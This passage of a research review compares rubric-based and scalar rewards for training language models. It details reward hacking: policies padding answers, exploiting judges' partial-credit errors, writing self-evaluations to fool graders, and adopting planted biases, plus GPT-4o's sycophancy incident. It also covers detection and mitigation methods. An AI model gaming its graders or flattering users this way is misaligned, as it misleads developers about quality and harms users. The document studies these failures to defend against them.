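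| Rubric, refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric, refined with four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The unrefined rubric did worse than the basic scalar reward model on win rate and about the same on HealthBench. Only rubrics refined with several excellent pairs beat every scalar model on both measures. Refinement also helped on general prompts and on finance prompts, where the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. However, the researchers tested the scalar models only on medicine.

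GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labeled the scalar models' training data and chose the winners. The researchers used one model for all three tasks so that a difference in preferences between the source of the reward and the final judge could not explain the results. This also means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a better check because doctors wrote its criteria, and the fully refined rubric led the best scalar model there by 4.8 points.

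The scalar baseline was fairly weak. It learned from one or two comparisons per prompt, while Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other developers have used up to 20 million samples. They argue that data on that scale is hard to find in specialized fields, which gives rubrics a practical advantage there. But the experiment doesn't show that rubrics beat a scalar reward model trained on plenty of data.

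The researchers also checked whether refining the rubric improved grading of strong answers, where their theory says it matters. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the original rubric to 49.2% after refinement with four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs, counting ties as errors. On pairs from the weaker starting model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain the training gains, though, because refinement with the pool of 16 models produced a better policy than Gemini's pairs alone but slightly lower accuracy on strong answers (47.9%).

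In longer runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair improved early, but their win rates and benchmark scores then fell quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains much longer, and overoptimization appeared only late in training. These runs are good evidence that refinement delays overoptimization, but they can't show whether overoptimization starts later with rubrics than with a scalar reward model, because they compare rubrics only with each other.

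### Training the rubric writer and the judge

The experiments described so far use ready-made models to write and apply the rubrics, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, trained models for both jobs. A language model read a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and wrote criteria to explain the preference. The criteria included hard rules, such as a paragraph limit, and broader principles, such as avoiding unnecessary elaboration. The researchers discarded any rubric that did not lead the same model to choose the preferred answer. They then trained one Qwen3-8B model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to pick the better of two answers using a rubric.

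Training mattered more than having a rubric. An untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and apply its own rubrics, averaged 57.7% across tests of reward models. Rubric-RM, the trained pair of models, averaged 70.1%, and the best competing model of similar size averaged 61.7%. But on the chat questions of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to attractive style, training raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 65.7%.

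Liu and colleagues then used Rubric-RM to label pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy scored 79.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.0 for Skywork and 78.6 for Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists. On InFoBench it scored 83.0, slightly below the published results for ArmoRM and the checklists. A medical version raised the HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while ArmoRM raised it to 22.5.

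Gaps this small are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues took many of the baseline scores from the checklist paper. When they retested the published checklist policy on InFoBench, it scored 81.5 instead of 84.1.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternate between training a rubric writer and a judge, keeping one fixed while the other learns. Their system, Rubric-ARM, rewards the judge for picking the labeled winner and for addressing every criterion in the required format. It rewards the rubric writer when the judge, using the rubric, picks the labeled winner. The researchers report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks and better policies with both DPO and online reinforcement learning.

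Both systems still learn from preferences, so they can inherit the same biases as a scalar reward model. If longer answers win more often in the data, Rubric-ARM's rubric writer can earn more reward by including criteria that favor detail. In *OpenRubrics*, scalar reward models chose the preferred and rejected answers for the science and medical data, so the rubrics had to explain those models' choices. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, a developer can read the criteria and notice a questionable one, but the judge still gives one overall verdict, which may not follow the criteria.

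### Whether longer answers explain the gains

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have a second score adjusted for length or style. The table shows how much each policy gained over the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after the adjustment.

| Grader used for training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, scalar | +11.3 | +5.3 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
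| Checklists | +2.7 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Rubric-RM | +13.5 | +5.1 | +1.6 | +10.3 |

Adjusting for answer length removes more than half of each policy's gain on AlpacaEval. Rubric-RM's gain shrinks by a larger share than Skywork's, and its small lead becomes a tie. This suggests that training on rubrics did not stop the policy from benefiting from longer answers.

On Arena-Hard, all three gains grow after the adjustment, and Rubric-RM has the largest. Its policy may have improved in ways that depended less on style. Together, the two benchmarks don't show that rubrics consistently reduce a policy's reliance on length and formatting. Skywork still beats the checklists on both adjusted scores.

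In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 is instructed not to let length affect its choice of winner. This is a weaker safeguard than a statistical adjustment, since length can influence judges even when their rubric includes an instruction to ignore it. In HealthBench, an answer earns points for each desired criterion it meets, so including more material can raise its score even if the additions make the answer harder to use.

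Rubric tests are similar to the rubric rewards used in training. To guard against this similarity, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reward hacking in rubric training, includes direct comparisons of answers by a judge without a rubric.

### Compute and training time

Rubric rewards usually take much more compute than scalar reward models, which need only one pass over each answer. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about 92 hours on eight H100 processors to grade their pairs with 25 samples per requirement, while training the policy took about 3 hours. With three samples, grading still took 32 hours, and the results on FollowBench became less consistent.

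The Skywork reward model had 27 billion parameters, while the checklist judge had 72 billion. *Chasing the Tail* compared an 8-billion-parameter reward model with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote and GPT-4.1-mini applied. These two comparisons did not give both methods equal compute, so part of the rubrics' advantage may come from stronger graders. Developers could spend the same money as they would on rubrics on a larger reward model or more preference comparisons, both of which reduced overoptimization in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

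*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes only the judge and keeps the starting policy, data, optimizer, aggregation rule and final evaluator the same. A better-controlled test could use this design to compare a rubric judge with a scalar reward model of equal cost.

Training time also limits what the gains can show about reward hacking. In the checklist experiment, the policy generated all its answers before DPO began, so it could not try new ways to exploit the grader as it learned. Liu and colleagues also relied mainly on this kind of preference training and leave online reinforcement learning to future work. Gunjal and colleagues trained online, but for only 300 steps. The early decline under unrefined rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* shows that a policy that looks better at one checkpoint can look worse at a later one.

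## Training runs in which models exploited the rubric

When a policy's benchmark score falls late in training, the policy may have learned to exploit its rubric, or it may have got worse for another reason. To find out which, researchers compare the training judge's scores with a reference judge's at regular intervals. Such experiments have found policies exploiting both the judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric.

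### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the model before GRPO training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92% of the time in both fields.

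A rising training reward can combine real improvement with growing exploitation. To separate them, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

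Suppose the training judge newly credits an answer to the warfarin question with the bleeding warning, worth 5, and the referral to a pharmacist, worth 2. If all three reference judges accept the warning but find no referral, the exploitation rate is 2/7, or 29%.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed at 15–21% |
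| Science, strong judge | Stayed at 19–28% |

Late in the weak medical run, almost two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. Larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

When real improvement slows, the rate can rise even if the number of false credits stays constant, because they make up a larger share of new credits. But other measurements also point to exploitation. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept climbing. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and ended at 27.7%. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

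The extent of exploitation under the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is less clear. The judge matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as closely as the panel members did, so it may have been right to give some of the credit that the panel rejected. Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit makes such cases less common but doesn't eliminate errors that the members share.

### How the judges were fooled

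Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that the training judge had wrongly credited. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error, which were about equally common. The examples below apply each kind to the warfarin question.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
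|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Warns of bleeding and lists signs that need urgent care | Only the warning |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Recommends paracetamol and explains why it is safer | The recommendation, with no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | A statement that ibuprofen can upset the stomach |

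The grading instructions required every judge to fail a criterion if any required part was missing, so passing a partly met criterion broke an explicit rule. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent many of these errors, although the researchers didn't test this.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The researchers conclude that the errors come from basic limits of rubric judging rather than the weaknesses of one model. However, the error categories depend partly on how GPT-5.4 described the errors, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel that had rejected the credits.

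### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge, to see what an accurate judge misses because of the rubric. The same three panel members judged both models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them. They preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

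In the comparison without rubrics, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Nearly half of the total weight was for stating specific facts. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content.

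During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the other group of criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can often meet such a criterion by adding a stock sentence telling the user to see a doctor.

The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Under these rubrics, an extra paragraph can raise the score but seldom lowers it. The omitted-qualities account predicts this result when one quality competes with another.

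The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01).

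The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with a 7 for an answer with none and a 1 for an answer with five or more. A longer answer therefore tends to score lower even if each claim is just as likely to be true. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, because each false statement can do harm, but the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that the policy's medical knowledge got worse.

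Judging with and without a rubric conflicted less on HealthBench prompts. The same trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31%, while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Its answers were only 1.7 times as long as the starting model's. The HealthBench gains in the previous section could therefore also have come with answers that the same judges would rate lower without a rubric.

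### What "rubric-free" judging shows about length

In earlier experiments, judges without a rubric often chose longer or more heavily formatted answers. But the panel usually preferred the shorter answers to the trained policy's, which were almost three times as long.

Mahmoud and colleagues call these judges "rubric-free", but the judges were instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness and factual correctness, before giving an overall score. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short answer that was fully accurate. The experiment therefore compared a detailed rubric for each prompt with a short set of general criteria that emphasized faults more.

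The result shows that the training rubrics gave little weight to qualities that most readers would want, and that mentioning those qualities was enough to reverse the verdict. It doesn't contradict the finding that judges with a bare prompt can be misled by length, because it doesn't test them. How much worse the trained answers were depends on how a reader balances completeness against brevity. Asking doctors to compare the same answers would help settle this, as would repeating the comparison with a judge given no criteria.

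Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The reference panel consists of language models, which may share errors with the training judges. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so their error ranges don't cover variation between training runs. The link between presence-based criteria and lower quality is a correlation, because they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was small, with a coefficient of 0.01.

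### The decline on unfamiliar prompts

A policy might satisfy its training rubrics too literally and still do well on other rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* tests this by training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and evaluating it on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

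Both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science, tested on research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark, the reference score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with scalar reward models.

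The training judge's errors were almost all in the policy's favor. At step 600 of the medical run, it accepted 41.5% of the criteria that the reference judge rejected and rejected 2.5% of those that the reference judge accepted. Late in the science run, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit. A fixed template can earn credit for being "well organized" on any prompt.

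The researchers point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall as the other rises. A reference judge whose errors change with the answers could produce this pattern, but the empty templates suggest that the answers did get worse. The study is not fully independent of the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, since both come from Scale AI and use the same collection of rubrics and the same weak judge.

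### Biases planted in the judge

In these runs, nobody knew in advance which of the judge's biases the policy would find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by planting a bias of their own. Their system, CHERRL, uses one judge to score the answer against its rubric and another to detect a chosen feature, such as self-praise:

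training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences on instruction-following tasks and health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

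| Planted preference | Start of hacking, instruction following | Start of hacking, health |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | No hacking |

The policy exploited a feature sooner when it appeared more often in good answers early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were only about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, and the policy was slow to exploit it. It exploited features that were about equally common in both groups much sooner. If natural biases work the same way, a policy should quickly exploit a judge's preference for length or headings, because good answers often have these features already. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six runs.

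The researchers suggest that hacking didn't emerge in the two runs because the policy rarely produced the feature that earned the bonus. This makes sense under GRPO, since the bonus can't affect the update if no answer in a group has the feature.

How quickly hacking spread also depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. Format hacking spread more slowly than the rest.

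Policies trained with a planted bias scored lower than those trained without one, but not always lower than before training. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without a planted bias raised the score from 31.7% to 33.3%, while the three hacked policies scored 23.7–27.3%. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8% to 47.4%. The self-praise policy fell to 36.1%, but the other two hacked policies finished slightly above their starting score.

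These runs show that a policy can find and exploit a bias without being told about it, but they don't measure how strong a typical judge's biases are. The 0.5 bonus equaled the rubric score that the researchers treated as the threshold for success. They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the policy still took longer to adopt features that were rare in good answers.

### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

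Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and it worked well against false credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced the damage measured without a rubric. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

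A better judge doesn't have to be one of the largest models. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same family as the strong judge, agreed with the reference panel on 90–91% of verdicts, although the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

Another option is to stop training before the policy gets worse. Running a panel of expensive judges at every checkpoint would show when to stop, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training teaches the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

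In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so under the weak judge it could not be used to detect the fall in the panel's score. The difference is still based on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect problems the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge runs, it kept improving almost to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting models.

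Wang and colleagues built a detector for CHERRL that works from training logs. A language-model agent compares early and late answers, looks for a feature that has become more common, and narrows down when the change began. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three runs. Each run had only one planted bias, so the task was easier than finding several natural ones that overlap.

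### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can rely on a shortcut that satisfies the same criterion at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* makes the reward for this shortcut unreliable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria, chosen again at each step. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

Dropping half the criteria during training doesn't change, on average, which answers the reward favors. But an answer that beats the others in its group only because it meets one criterion keeps that advantage only about half the time, while an answer that is better on many criteria usually keeps its lead. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

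The table shows the reference judge's average score over steps 400–600.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

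The largest gain from dropping criteria is 7 points, for the 8B policy on science. But dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and barely raised the peak. That policy fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, well above the 57.4% average in the later part of the run with half the criteria dropped.

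The medical gains are also within the variation between runs. The researchers trained the 4B policy twice on medicine with half the criteria dropped, and the runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The table uses the first score, and with the second the 3-point gain would disappear. They ran nearly every other setting only once, so the larger science gains are more convincing than the medical ones.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy may remain when another is dropped. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point figure is for the 4B policy on medicine, where dropping criteria separately did better in an earlier pair of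 runs.

The 8B medical policy did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with the full rubric. It also did slightly worse with a different method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers in a group differ most. The researchers suggest that this method may add weight to the criteria the policy is learning to exploit, but they tested only a simplified version of it, in one run.

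### Adding criteria for faults

Dropping criteria cannot add a quality that the rubric omits, but a developer can add negative criteria, which penalize known faults. Mahmoud and colleagues report that policies trained with AdvancedIF (2025), an instruction-following benchmark and training method, wrote verbose evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and that the developers then added criteria against such tricks. Viswanathan and colleagues similarly added a requirement to every checklist after their policies began writing overviews instead of answers.

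*Rubric Dropout* notes that these criteria take effort to write. They also cover only faults that somebody has anticipated or seen, and they work only if the judge can detect those faults.

A yes-or-no criterion may also fail to discourage additional errors. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, criteria requiring factual correctness carried 3.6% of the weight. The trained policy met them slightly more often than the starting model did (39.1% versus 36.2%), even though its rating for factual correctness fell. One reason could be that an answer fails such a criterion whether it has one error or five, so the policy loses no reward on that criterion by adding errors to an already incorrect answer. This explanation is tentative because the two measures don't cover exactly the same prompts. The researchers suggest negative criteria and a different balance of weights as remedies, which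 still need a controlled test.

### Revising the rubric during training

Developers can also look for new faults as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing answers during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite its argument that a rubric written before training can miss behavior that appears only later. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that researches a question and writes a report.

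This approach applies the theoretical suggestion described earlier that an objective should change as different qualities need attention. But Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops, and that the criteria can drift from their original purpose. For example, if a model compares two padded answers and turns a feature of the winner into a new criterion, the revised rubric could reward padding more than the old one did.

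A changing rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret, because a score of 0.8 may reflect different standards at step 100 and step 500. A fixed reference judge that the rubric writer cannot influence is therefore especially useful.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. A language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

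In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds a check for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with a known winner, using the same judge throughout. Average accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0% with the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria.

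Having the attacking model write a complete bad answer made a difference. When it only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.7%. On difficult chat questions, accuracy was 69.1%, below the 74.7% for unrevised rubrics. Asgari and colleagues had similarly found that a model asked to review a rubric can make it worse.

The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 prompts from real chatbot users. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

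| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* rubrics | RubricArmor rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce reward hacking, because the policies stayed ahead after the adjustment. But adjusting for length reduced RubricArmor's improvement in the Qwen2.5-7B policy's win rate from 11.9 points to 4.7. The researchers also didn't track the training reward against a reference score, so the results don't show whether the policies exploited the revised rubrics less over time. The system can repair only defects that its own models recognize, and errors by the judge that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

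### Checking criteria with code

Some criteria require a number, a date or a name that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train models that answer questions about images. In its method, RLR3, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge model handles the other criteria. Neither model is given the image, and the extracting model is not given the correct value, so it can't copy it. Under the scoring rule, an answer that fails an essential criterion cannot make up the loss on optional ones.

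The researchers wrote 1,000 bad answers and counted how often the system gave an answer credit for a criterion it did not meet.

| Type of bad answer | Wrongly credited, with code checks | Wrongly credited, without code checks |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Code checks reduced false credit for every type of bad answer, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary answers. But answers written to fool the system could still win false credit, because a language model has to find the value that the program checks. They did so on 21.4% of code-checked criteria and 13.7% of judged ones, though the two groups contain different criteria, so the rates are not directly comparable. When the extracting model could see the correct value, their overall rate of false credit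 rose from 18.0% to 22.4%.

Training with RLR3 raised average scores across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewards that checked only the final answer. The researchers did not train a policy on the same rubrics with a judge alone, so these gains may come from the additional criteria rather than the code checks. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data they used to train and test the judge, but probably far fewer in a rubric for medical advice or an essay.

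## Reports from deployed systems

In the experiments above, the policies that exploited their rubrics were mostly small models, and the researchers knew exactly what reward they were training on. Companies train their deployed models on several rewards at once, change other parts of the training between versions, and decide how much of this to publish. Their reports can show that a known fault reached users, but they seldom identify its cause, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model with one reward removed.

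### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

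The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how much the weights can change a policy's behavior. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The honest answer's combined score is 0.25 higher if the primary signal has 70% of the weight, but 0.25 lower if the two signals have equal weight. Under the training objective described earlier, with β = 0.1 and a starting policy equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy gives the honest answer 92% of the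 time in the first case and 8% in the second.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights. It also didn't say whether the primary signal came from a scalar reward model, a judge with written criteria or a mixture of the two, so the incident can't be counted as a failure of one type of reward or the other.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records the user's immediate reaction to an answer. If the model encourages someone to quit a job, they may rate the answer highly and regret quitting months later, but the rating won't reflect that regret.

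### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, including tests of the model's behavior, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, which is much the same kind of evidence the new reward used. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well in them. Lamparth and colleagues advise that the judge of quality should not share a specification with the reward, and this applies to human judges too.

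Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. As with InstructGPT's labeling instructions, the written standard had no effect where it was needed.

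OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give hands-on testing more weight. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to change its training methods to steer models away from sycophancy.

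The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and hedged it with "may have" and "likely". It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data. Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so it didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data either.

In the laboratory, people chose mildly flattering answers only about half the time. ChatGPT's users could still have pushed the model toward flattery, because they choose when to leave a rating and training can turn a slight average preference into consistent behavior.

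### A reward that favored goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward used to train Nerdy, one of its optional personalities. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. By GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough for users to notice.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Investigators then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher.

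This comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the answer. Playful answers may mention goblins more often and also suit a personality meant to be playful, so the reward may not have responded to the word itself. The difference hardly matters for training, because the policy will mention goblins more often if answers that mention them tend to score higher.

More troublingly, the habit spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in those answers, although the reward applied only to answers written with the instructions. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop contributed, in which some of the policy's answers mentioning the creatures became example answers for later training and made the next model more likely to mention them. Investigators found many such answers in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons,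 trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, against mentioning such creatures.

The post doesn't specify what kind of grader produced the Nerdy reward. It may have been a model trained on human preferences or a language model given a written description of the personality. The case shows that a surface cue nobody intended to reward can spread through a commercial model, but it is not evidence that preference-trained rewards cause this more often than rubrics do.

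### Estimating the effect of style on votes

Outsiders can also analyze public votes on deployed models. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' choices between two answers. This gives each model a single strength, much as a reward model gives each answer a single score. A model that wins votes through length or formatting gets a higher strength.

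LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt to separate style from substance in Chatbot Arena's rankings. The method, style control, adds four features to the rating formula: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + sum of [coefficient × style difference])

style difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), then normalized

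Dividing by the total makes the differences proportional. Before normalization, a 20-token gap becomes a difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The fit then estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
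| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong model. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins 51% of the time. The formatting coefficients are larger when the fit leaves out length, probably because heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so the coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

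The adjustment moved some models a long way. The table shows their places before and after controlling for all four features.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
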